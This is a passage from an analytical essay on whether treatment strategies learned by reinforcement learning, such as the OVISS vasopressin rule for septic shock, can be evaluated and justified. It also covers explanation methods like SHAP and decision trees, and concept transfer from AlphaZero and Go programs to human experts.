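*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used RL to look for a better time to start vasopressin. Its system, OVISS, learned from the records of 3,608 patients in California who were already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers divided each hospital stay into hours, up to 120. For each hour, the system received measurements such as blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and lactate (a chemical that can build up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen). It then chose whether to start vasopressin, but did not choose the dose.

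OVISS had to learn from what doctors had done and how their patients fared, because it couldn't experiment on patients the way AlphaGo Zero could experiment with strange moves. Engineers call this kind of learning *offline* RL.

The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive care doctors, sets out the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
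| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure back up to the target within four hours | +1 |
| Lower organ failure score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

The reviewer thought these values seemed arbitrary. If we count only the points for survival and death, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as a patient who dies there after 44 hours (44 − 20), though no doctor would call those outcomes equally good.

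Kalimouttou and colleagues then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Doctors had given vasopressin to 31% of them, and the rule would have recommended it for 87%. The rule would also have recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose, typically 0.20 µg/kg/min compared with the doctors' 0.37, and in patients with less organ failure. The recommended start was only slightly earlier, at a median of four hours after the shock began instead of five.

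The researchers checked, hour by hour, whether the doctors had done what the rule recommended. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that agreement with the rule was associated with lower odds of dying in the hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Agreement was also associated with much lower odds of needing a kidney machine.

These are associations in old records, so they could reflect *confounding*, a hidden difference between patients that affects both their treatment and their chance of survival. The researchers calculated that a hidden factor could explain the result if it raised both by about 46%, which isn't an especially large increase. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, and either could affect both treatment and survival.

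### Explanations that came after the result

A doctor who wanted to follow the rule would need to write down why it works. A method called SHAP ranked the time since the shock began, the organ failure score, the norepinephrine dose and lactate as the most important inputs. This ranking is some evidence of why the system recommended this, but it doesn't explain why starting early should help a patient.

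Kalimouttou and colleagues offered five possible mechanisms for this. Vasopressin might make up for a shortage of the body's own supply, raise the filtering pressure in the kidneys, or spare patients high doses of norepinephrine, which can disturb the heart. The rule might detect subtle patterns that doctors miss. Or an early start might mean that doctors were watching the patient closely, and that attention could have helped more than the drug. They added that confounding might have obscured the true effect.

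They presented all of these explanations as possibilities, so they weren't rationalizing, but the same explanations could become rationalizations in a patient's chart. "Started early to correct a vasopressin deficiency" would sound fine to most intensive care doctors, but vasopressin levels weren't among the system's inputs. If the last mechanism is correct, a doctor who copies the timing without the extra attention may see no benefit.

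The rule would be easier to justify if a short version worked as well. The study tested three simple rules: start when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, start when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or start when blood pressure is still low at least 12 hours after the shock began. All three were associated with significantly higher odds of death than the doctors' actual decisions. But all three wait for severe or prolonged shock, whereas OVISS usually starts earlier, so this result doesn't prove that OVISS is too complicated to summarize. A fairer test would have included a simple rule that starts early, such as at 0.2 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of OVISS's apparent benefit comes from its complexity.

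The result also depended on choices the researchers made. When they reduced the weight on later rewards by lowering one setting from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio moved to 0.91 (confidence interval 0.79 to 1.11) and was no longer statistically significant. The result also lost significance when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or weighted the parts of the reward equally. Losing significance doesn't show that the rule is wrong. But the biological explanations can't account for this sensitivity, because a patient's shortage of vasopressin doesn't depend on the length of the model's time steps. A doctor who cited only the odds ratio of 0.81 would leave out evidence that another qualified doctor would want to see.

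### What old records can say about a new treatment

Kalimouttou and colleagues also used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made under an old one. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have acted. Each patient's record gets a weight:

w = (p₁ ÷ b₁) × (p₂ ÷ b₂) × … × (p_T ÷ b_T)

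Here T is the number of steps, p is the probability that the new policy would take the action the doctor took at that step, and b is the probability that doctors would take it in that situation. The estimated value of the new policy is then a weighted average of the patients' total rewards, G:

value = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_nG_n) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n)

If the new policy always chooses a single action, p is 1 when the doctor took that action and 0 otherwise. One disagreement makes the whole weight zero, so the record contributes nothing to the estimate.

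Suppose each of 10,217 records has 10 steps, and at each step doctors have an even chance of doing what the policy would do. The chance that a record matches the policy at every step is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so only about 10 records count. Each has the same weight, 1,024, so the estimate is the average result of those 10 patients. If six of them survived, the estimated survival rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 88%.

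| Chance of a match at each step | Records that match for all 10 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 3,562 |
| 70% | about 289 |
| 50% | about 10 |

Therefore, the more novel a policy is, the less evidence past records can provide for it. A policy that nearly always agrees with doctors is easy to evaluate, but doctors can learn little from it.

The example isn't an estimate for OVISS, because real decisions in successive hours aren't independent and the researchers' policy probabilities needn't have been 0 or 1. But the overlap between the rule and doctors' decisions was clearly limited. At least 5,698 patients for whom the rule would have started vasopressin never received it. Doctors started it in the same hour as the rule for only 14% of the 2,362 patients who received it and for whom the rule recommended it.

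The rule still scored 31 points higher than the doctors overall by this method, with a confidence interval of 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients held out for testing, the interval was −48 to 129, so the doctors could have been better there. The Bottom Line points out that the method gives the least weight to patients for whom the rule and the doctors disagreed, and these may be the difficult cases where advice would matter most. The probabilities b came from a separate model trained to copy the doctors, and the study doesn't report that model's accuracy.

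A useful figure for the file is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which shows roughly how many equally weighted records an estimate rests on. In the worked example it is 10. A hospital that wrote "tested on 10,217 patients" without giving the effective sample size would be very misleading about its evidence. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that researchers report this figure, along with several different estimates and a comparison with simple clinical rules.

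*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) applied offline RL to drugs against blood clots, using a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. The effective sample size was 0.21%, too small for importance sampling, so the researchers instead trained a model to predict the long-run reward of following the new policy. They found a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.048). When they added a reward for an intermediate outcome, the evidence seemed much stronger (p = 0.0002). They attribute the apparent improvement to confounding. An auditor or a medical board that saw only the second p-value would probably have found it convincing.

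Doctors treating sepsis sometimes stop drugs like norepinephrine because a dying patient has moved to comfort care. The records may not distinguish these cases from ones where doctors stopped the drugs because the patient was improving. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that standard evaluation can miss this confounding. A system could learn to take the drugs away from very sick patients, and the weights wouldn't correct this because the doctor's reason isn't in the data.

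Researchers also compare policies on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark built from hospital records. When a policy picks a treatment that has too little support in the records, the benchmark assumes by default that it works as well as the average supported treatment. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) reports that under this assumption, a policy that chooses treatments at random scores 0.780, almost the same as the doctors' 0.782. If an unsupported treatment instead ends the simulated stay, the random policy scores 0.008 and the doctors 0.416. A novel treatment is very likely to be unsupported, so its score may come mostly from the assumption.

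### A trial of earlier vasopressin

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems by comparing patients who get the new treatment with others who don't. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes such a trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Each hospital switched between two strategies in random order: start vasopressin when the dose of other drugs that raise blood pressure reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, or wait until it reached 0.4. The main outcome was death within 28 days.

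The results came out in October 2026. Among 3,959 patients, starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor recovery, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026).

This trial didn't test OVISS, because it applied one threshold to everybody, whereas OVISS weighs several measurements for each patient. Supporters of OVISS can fairly say that the timing has to be individual. But the easiest way to justify the rule to a colleague is to say that earlier vasopressin saves lives, and the trial is strong evidence against that as a general claim. Supporters are left arguing that OVISS identifies which patients need vasopressin early, and nobody can state in a sentence which patients those are.

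*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review for clinicians, already cites OVISS among the evidence that doctors may be able to start vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than guidelines recommend. *ABC’S of AI* called for caution because the benefit in OVISS was larger than expected. It noted that earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found at most a small reduction in deaths (a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval that included no effect).

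A small study published in November 2026 gives another reason not to treat agreement with a rule as proof that the rule is good. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min and not before. Following that rule was also associated with fewer deaths (30.6% against 52.6%). Among patients whose doctors departed from it, those given vasopressin too early had more irregular heart rhythms than those not given it when the protocol called for it, although that comparison involved only 57 people. The two rules overlap, but half of the patients treated under OVISS would start below 0.20, when under this protocol doctors should wait.

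No published trial appears to have tested the OVISS rule itself. Its developers plan to introduce it in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* puts several steps between studies of old records and routine use, including silent deployment, in which the system runs on current patients but nobody acts on its advice. If a doctor cited OVISS in a chart in 2025 and said how weak the evidence was at the time, the note remains accurate. A doctor who cites OVISS now should also mention the trial.

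### The AI Clinician

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a famous predecessor of OVISS that uses RL to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from data on 17,083 intensive care patients, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if the patient had died. Komorowski's team concluded, again from old records, that the treatments it selected were better on average than those doctors chose.

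In 2019 Russell Jeter and colleagues looked at what the system recommended for individual patients and doubted that it had learned the best strategies. *Position* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis data, in which the results varied greatly with the scoring method and how researchers set up the problem. In some, policies that acted at random beat RL.

The AI Clinician's developers studied its safety themselves. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) asked experts to help define four plainly dangerous decisions, such as giving the maximum dose of a blood pressure drug to a patient whose pressure is already high. Doctors had made one of the four in 21,489 of 984,269 recorded decisions. The AI Clinician would have done so 6% less often. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty of 30 points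 for each such decision, after which it would have made them 12% less often than doctors.

A hospital could put this kind of evidence in its file without knowing the system's reasons. The evidence comes from checking behavior against a list of stated dangers, which a reviewer can dispute. But the list covers only dangers that experts thought of, and a novel strategy may bring others. Good decisions may also count as errors, since doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high on purpose after certain brain hemorrhages. Some of the human "errors" probably involved dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment.

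### What doctors do with the advice

Even a good policy helps only if doctors can tell when to follow it. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a blood pressure drug for patients described on a screen. For some patients they saw the AI Clinician's suggestion, and for others they also saw which measurements had influenced it most. The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and adding an explanation made no measurable difference, with an average shift of 85 ml an hour. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice.

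Several participants complained that the measurements in the explanation didn't seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues doubt that an explanation based on patterns doctors don't normally see would persuade them. This is a serious problem for novel solutions, because a faithful explanation of an unfamiliar strategy may well look wrong to an expert. A developer who wants doctors to accept the system therefore has a reason to give them a more familiar explanation instead.

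In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested how 38 doctors responded to AI advice in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients. The researchers invented the AI's advice and made two of the six recommendations unsafe, with extreme over- or underdoses. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or ask for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones.

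The screen also showed four kinds of explanation, and eye trackers worked for 19 of the doctors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) found that these doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself, and they didn't look appreciably longer at the explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a difference, but the results give no sign that the explanations helped doctors catch bad advice.

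They seem to have caught it because the doses looked wrong. That works well for a dangerous error, but a valuable new treatment may look wrong too. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which an adviser gives better results on average but is occasionally mistaken and offers no reasons that would help anyone recognize the mistakes. A doctor who always obeys it will sometimes harm a patient whom ordinary judgment would have protected, but following it only when it seems reasonable means discarding much of what is new in its advice. Its better average results are a good reason to consider the advice, but they are little evidence of whether it is right for a particular patient.

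*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a model's average performance can mislead. The study tested a sepsis model that isn't an RL system. It finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. When evaluated by weighted importance sampling, the model outperformed the original doctors across 6,928 patients, but its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, where doctors would most want help.

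The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 critical care doctors. Those who saw a single recommended treatment chose one of the best options 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have given them only 31.8%. Doctors without advice chose one of the best options 47.1% of the time, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. A panel of five experts had decided which options were best, so a treatment better than anything experts would choose couldn't have counted as one of them.

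When the advice was poor, doctors often chose an option close to it, for instance by accepting the recommended amount of fluid but changing the other drug. These adapted plans were usually much better than plans further from the advice. Under the American guidance for medical boards, a doctor who follows a recommendation should provide a rationale, and one who departs from it should give a written reason. A doctor who adapts a recommendation partly follows it and partly departs from it, so to write an accurate note, the doctor would have to record which part came from the system, which part they changed, and why.

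## Can a learned strategy be put into terms the profession recognizes?

A doctor who adapts a system's advice can explain the change in medical terms. The part the doctor kept is harder to explain, because a policy that outputs only a dose gives no reasons for it. Developers can supply an explanation by scoring how much each input influenced the dose, approximating the policy with short rules, or having a language model write a justification. They can also try to teach experts the strategy so that the experts can explain it themselves.

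### Scoring the inputs

SHAP, the attribution method that ranked OVISS's inputs, uses *Shapley values*, a way from game theory to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Imagine that Helen's system rates the two-drug rotation at 0.8 and looks at only two things, her liver test (A) and her recent flare-ups (B). Without either, the rating would be 0.2. With the liver test alone it would be 0.5, and with the flare-ups alone 0.3. How much the liver test adds depends on whether the system already has the flare-ups, so the method works out both orders and takes the average:

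| Input | Added if it comes first | Added if it comes second | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: liver test | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B: flare-ups | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.2 |

The two values add up to 0.6, which is the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8. For any number of inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

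Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the output when the system has only the inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Helen's doctor could truthfully write that the liver test counted twice as much as the flare-ups. That would describe the system's reasons, though not in much depth. It wouldn't show that the rotation is easier on her liver, because the scores could be exactly the same if the system had learned its preference from a quirk in its training records.

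The scores also don't show how the inputs work together. On their own, the liver test adds 0.3 and the flare-ups add 0.1, so a third of the total rise comes only from having both. A different system in which the liver test always added 0.4 and the flare-ups always added 0.2 would get the same Shapley values. A new treatment idea may well be that two ordinary findings mean something different in combination, and a list of scores would not show this.

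Attribution is probably most useful as a warning. For instance, it could show Daniel's adviser how much the container fund's rating depended on its steady recorded price.

### Different methods, different scores

The system needs a number for the liver test, so SHAP can't simply leave the test out. Instead, it substitutes values from a reference group of other patients. Somebody has to choose that group, and the choice changes the test's score for the same recommendation. Helen's result gets a high score when compared with all arthritis patients, because most of them have healthy livers and her result is unusual, but a score near zero when compared with patients whose livers are already damaged, because it is ordinary among them.

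LIME, another explanation method, makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to how the output responds. *Counterfactual* methods look for a small change that would have reversed the decision. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed said they ran into disagreements between explanation methods in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that practitioners then have little evidence about which explanation, if any, to trust, and proposes training models so that the methods agree more. A reviewer should give such agreement less weight, because developers trained for it and two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

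Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make the most thorough case against these methods in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person's income, which was based on 12 inputs. SHAP gave a lot of weight to the first input, while a counterfactual method gave the most weight to the ninth. In a credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person.

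Even with a single method, the explanation can depend on details of the model that hardly affect its predictions. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on diabetes data that agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the two differently for a patient on whom they agreed. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels, so a doctor could have seen sensible-looking explanations of a model that had learned nothing about cancer.

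They conclude that a complicated model generally has no unique true reason for a decision. This seems right for claims about how much each factor contributed, such as "the liver test accounted for two thirds", because each method defines a contribution differently. But some claims about a system's reasons are simply true or false, such as the claim that it stops recommending the rotation when an engineer reruns it with a normal liver test. A record of that rerun is much easier to check than a percentage, although it shows the effect of only one change.

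### Who chooses the explanation

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between contexts where the parties' interests align and contexts where they conflict. In a *cooperative* context, such as debugging a model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, and comparing several helps. In an *adversarial* context, such as a bank explaining a refused loan, the bank chooses the explanation method, its settings and the reference group, and it doesn't want the customer to win a complaint. It can pick an explanation that suits it without misreporting any calculation.

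Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can also make both methods give misleading explanations. Bordt and colleagues trace this weakness to the fact that explanation methods often test a model on artificial cases unlike any real person. A bank could build a model that rejects real applicants because of their postal code but judges artificial ones by income, and the explanation would then list income. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) surveys such attacks and the defenses against them, and still calls for better explanation methods and better ways to evaluate them.

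Bordt and colleagues treat medical diagnosis as somewhat cooperative, which is fair while Helen and her doctor both want her to get better. But people often read professional records after the relationship has broken down. If the rotation harms her, her lawyer will read an explanation that the hospital or the developer selected. An audit firm also knows that an inspector may read its file. Because the FRC accepts post hoc explanations, the firm has some freedom to choose which one the inspector sees.

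A firm could limit this freedom by choosing the method, its settings and the reference group before it sees any results, and recording those choices in its central records. That would stop it from picking whichever explanation it liked best, though the explanation it gets might still be poor. Bordt and colleagues prefer that examiners ignore the explanations and test the system themselves, since anyone who can run the system to check an explanation can also run it to look for bad decisions. This works for an inspector with access to the system, but for another auditor who has only the file, the file would have to contain the tests.

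### Copying the policy into short rules

An attribution covers one decision at a time. Distillation into a tree tries to describe the whole policy. Engineers run the policy on thousands of situations, record what it chooses in each, and train a small set of if-then rules to make the same choices. For Helen's system, the result might be:

- If the liver test is normal, stay on one drug.
- If it is abnormal and she has had fewer than four flare-ups this year, lower the dose.
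- If it is abnormal and she has had four or more, alternate two drugs.

A rheumatologist could read these rules in seconds, disagree with them, or design a trial to test them. The rules don't explain why alternating the drugs should help or why the limit is four, so the doctor would still need a reason to follow them. But they state the strategy in terms other rheumatologists use, which Kalimouttou and colleagues could not do for OVISS. If a short decision tree copied OVISS well, supporters of OVISS could say which patients need vasopressin early.

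In *From Black Box to Bedside*, Lan, Yu and Charles used RL to train neural networks on records of intensive care patients, producing policies for treating sepsis. The baseline policy's agreement with clinicians was only 0.231. Agreement rose to 0.906 when they added *behavior cloning*, which also rewards the network for imitating what the clinicians did. They then distilled the learned policies into shallow decision trees, which copied them with a *fidelity* of at least 0.998, where 1 is a perfect copy.

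This apparently complete success came after imitation had removed most of what was new in the policy, reducing its differences with clinicians from about 77% of decisions to about 9%. A policy that mostly does what clinicians already do is much easier to explain in terms they recognize.

Lan and colleagues report that imitation didn't reduce the policy's estimated value. One interpretation is that most of the original disagreements were worthless, some perhaps as trivial as slightly different doses, and that dropping them improved the policy. The other is that the estimate didn't reflect whether a disagreement was good or bad, a familiar weakness of estimates from old records. In either case, nobody has shown that the 9% that remain are discoveries.

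High fidelity can also be misleading. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 decisions and recommends something novel in 100 of them. A tree that always recommends ordinary treatment would have a fidelity of 0.99 but leave out every novel solution. The trees from Lan and colleagues don't seem to have this problem, because a fidelity of 0.998 allows about 20 errors in 10,000 decisions, far fewer than the roughly 940 where the policy would depart from clinicians. But a hospital using a tree to explain a novel treatment should ask for the fidelity on the novel decisions alone.

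A decision tree that reproduces every choice the policy made may still use different information. If two blood tests usually rise and fall together, the tree can rely on one while the policy relies on the other, and nobody would notice until a patient came in with only one of them raised.

A simple way around this is to discard the network and use the tree instead. The rule that applied to a patient is then the real reason for the system's output, and the hospital can print it in the chart. If fidelity is 0.998, the switch changes very few decisions. Bordt and colleagues also expect simple, readable models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties' interests conflict. This approach fails when a policy is too complicated for any short tree to copy, as the most novel policies may be.

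In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checks where a policy leads. COOL-MC builds a model of only those patient states that a trained policy can reach, and labels them in clinically meaningful terms. A program called a *model checker* can then calculate whether the model has a stated property. A hospital might ask how likely a patient with falling blood pressure is to develop organ failure under the policy. The answer would be in the profession's own language and wouldn't depend on anybody's account of the policy's reasons, but it would be true of the model, and real patients may behave differently.

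### Having a language model write the justification

The quickest way to put a learned strategy into terms the profession recognizes is to ask a language model to do it. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran et al., 2026) describes a system that does this. It recommends no treatment, fluids, a drug to raise blood pressure, or both. An RL policy proposes one of these options, but two other models, trained to predict treatments from patient data, can override it. If either predicts fluids or the drug with enough confidence, the system recommends that treatment instead.

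The system produces the rationale after the treatment has been chosen. It searches a collection of expert material on sepsis for passages related to the patient's condition and the treatment. A language model then uses this information to write a short explanation of why the treatment suits the patient. One sample explanation attributes the blood pressure drug to persistently low pressure and raised lactate, and the other attributes a decision not to treat to stable vital signs and normal lactate.

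The language model never receives the policy's calculations, so it can only work out what would justify the choice. It gets the same instructions whether the choice came from the RL policy or from a model that overrode it. This setup is very close to the separate text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

Kumar and colleagues' results show how far a written reason could be from the actual basis for a decision. To check their data, they trained a model of the same type as one of the two that can override the policy, and ranked the inputs it used to predict treatment. Oxygen level and platelet count ranked first and second. Ethnicity ranked sixth, ahead of systolic blood pressure (the upper reading), and lactate isn't among the eight medical and personal inputs they list. An overall ranking can't show what decided a particular case. Still, if ethnicity did change a decision, a language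 model that has to write a medical reason from a collection of expert advice would be very unlikely to mention it.

Kumar and colleagues describe the rationales as clinically sound and say that the system's plain-language explanations support auditing. They print two samples but report no test of whether such texts match what drove the choice. One simple test would be to tell the language model that the system had chosen a different treatment. If the model justified that treatment just as fluently, its fluency would be no evidence for its explanation of the actual choice. Another test would be to request a rationale twice for the same patient and treatment. The two reasons might well differ, because the researchers set the model's *temperature*, which controls how random its wording is, to 4.7, where 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged.

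This design is especially bad for novel solutions. The expert collection describes established treatment, so a search for Helen's rotation would find passages about each drug separately, and the language model would build a conventional argument out of them. Her doctor would then have a note that made an untried treatment look routine, and would be less likely to notice that it needed better evidence. The sepsis system itself may not propose many novel treatments, since its reported accuracy of 83% seems to measure how often it matched the treatment in the records, which would count a novel treatment as a mistake.

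The same text could be useful if it were labeled differently. Arguments for and against a treatment, with references the doctor can look up, are a draft of the grounds for the treatment. They become a rationalization when the system presents them as the reason it chose the treatment. Developers could also give the language model real information about the policy, such as which model made the choice and which changes to the patient's data would have reversed it. A reviewer could then check the text against that information, though someone would still have to do the checking.

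### Teaching experts the new idea

All of these methods describe a strategy in terms that experts already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, criticize earlier research for forcing machine knowledge into what humans already know. They studied AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo Zero that learned chess by playing against itself. They wanted to find ideas in it that chess players didn't have and teach players those ideas.

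When AlphaZero considers a position, its neural network produces thousands of internal numbers. The researchers defined a concept as a set of weights on those numbers, v. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rated lower, and looked for weights that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ stands for the internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a worse one. In other words, the weighted total had to be at least as high when AlphaZero played its plan as when it didn't. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.) Among the weights that met this condition, they chose a set that kept the total size of the weights as small as possible, which tends to leave most of them at zero.

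This gave them far too many candidates, so they applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that they could reproduce better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

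Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on some of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no name or description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
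| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which is about right for a study of four people. The new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. The players may also have learned only to expect a strange answer. The human study had no control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, which could have ruled this out. The researchers did make that comparison with the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned much more from positions that shared a concept than from a random selection.

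One chess puzzle shows how a novel solution can be explained. The grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a good central square at once. AlphaZero first used the bishop to make a threat elsewhere, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the same square. The detour matters because the advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, which lets White give up the queen several moves later and come out ahead. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing.

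Any strong player could follow that explanation and check it by playing the line with and without the pawn's advance. It uses ordinary chess vocabulary in a new combination. So someone who studies a surprising move closely enough can sometimes state the grounds for it in recognized terms. Those grounds explain why the move works, but they may not match what happened inside AlphaZero.

The concept that connects this puzzle with others is harder to express. The researchers describe it as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture it fully. They add that describing a concept in existing words makes it sound like an old one, and that a truly new idea may need a new word. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar difficulty in another strong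 chess network. They could detect human ideas, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that contribute more to its playing strength.

Finding the right move is different from explaining it to a colleague. The grandmasters wrote down their thoughts, but the study didn't test whether those notes would help another player who hadn't seen the puzzles. This matters for professional records because an experienced auditor who opens a file is in the same position as that other player.

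### What Go players learned

Chess has only this small experiment, but Go has decades of game records. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. It scored each move with KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. If KataGo's best move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the player's move scored 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

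The average quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong programs became available in 2017. Players also made novel moves earlier in the game. A game's novel move was defined as the first one to produce a sequence nobody in the records had played before. After adjustment for the player and the stage of the game, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves before AlphaGo, and only about 0.09 points lower afterward.

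The players seem to have learned something general that they could apply to new positions, rather than just memorizing the programs' moves. When the researchers removed the human moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21 almost every game has reached a position that neither player can have seen before. Players also responded better right after an opponent departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorized sequence would not have helped.

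A program supplied the scores, so players who came to think more like programs would score better by definition. Other changes in 2016 and 2017 could also have raised the scores, but *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a natural experiment that makes the programs the likely cause. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

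Programs are now standard tools for teaching and reviewing games, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. A player who makes a move like AlphaGo's move 37 today can probably cite many analyzed games to justify it, not only a program's record. The reader of the justification will have studied with the same kind of program. Documentation rules depend on what both the writer and the reader know, and that knowledge has changed.

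### Professions without a scoreboard

KataGo was unusually good for teaching Go because it can score any move within moments, a player can take the move back and try another, and every game ends in a clear result. Clear results also let Schut and colleagues treat AlphaZero's moves as correct answers, since those results had already proved that it played better than the people it was teaching. Their filter tests whether another network can learn a concept, not whether the concept is good. Doctors could probably learn from examples to recognize the patients for whom OVISS starts vasopressin early, but if the rule is wrong, they would repeat its mistakes even without the software.

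In medicine, the results of a strategy come slowly and depend a lot on luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 30% to 27%, a trial needs about 3,500 patients in each group (at the usual 5% significance level). A doctor who treats 50 such patients a year would need 140 years to see enough for both groups, so doctors can't learn the value of a new strategy from their own cases as Go players can. They need trials, and it takes several years to answer one question with a large trial. Simulated patients would provide results much faster, but doctors would then be learning the simulator's assumptions.

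Investment results are easy to count but hard to learn from. A trading desk knows its profit every evening, but the strategy in which two funds both hold back is profitable for each only while the other does the same. The rules of Go, by contrast, don't change when an opponent changes software. Daniel's adviser may have to wait ten years to find out whether the container fund suited Daniel, and that result will come from only one client.

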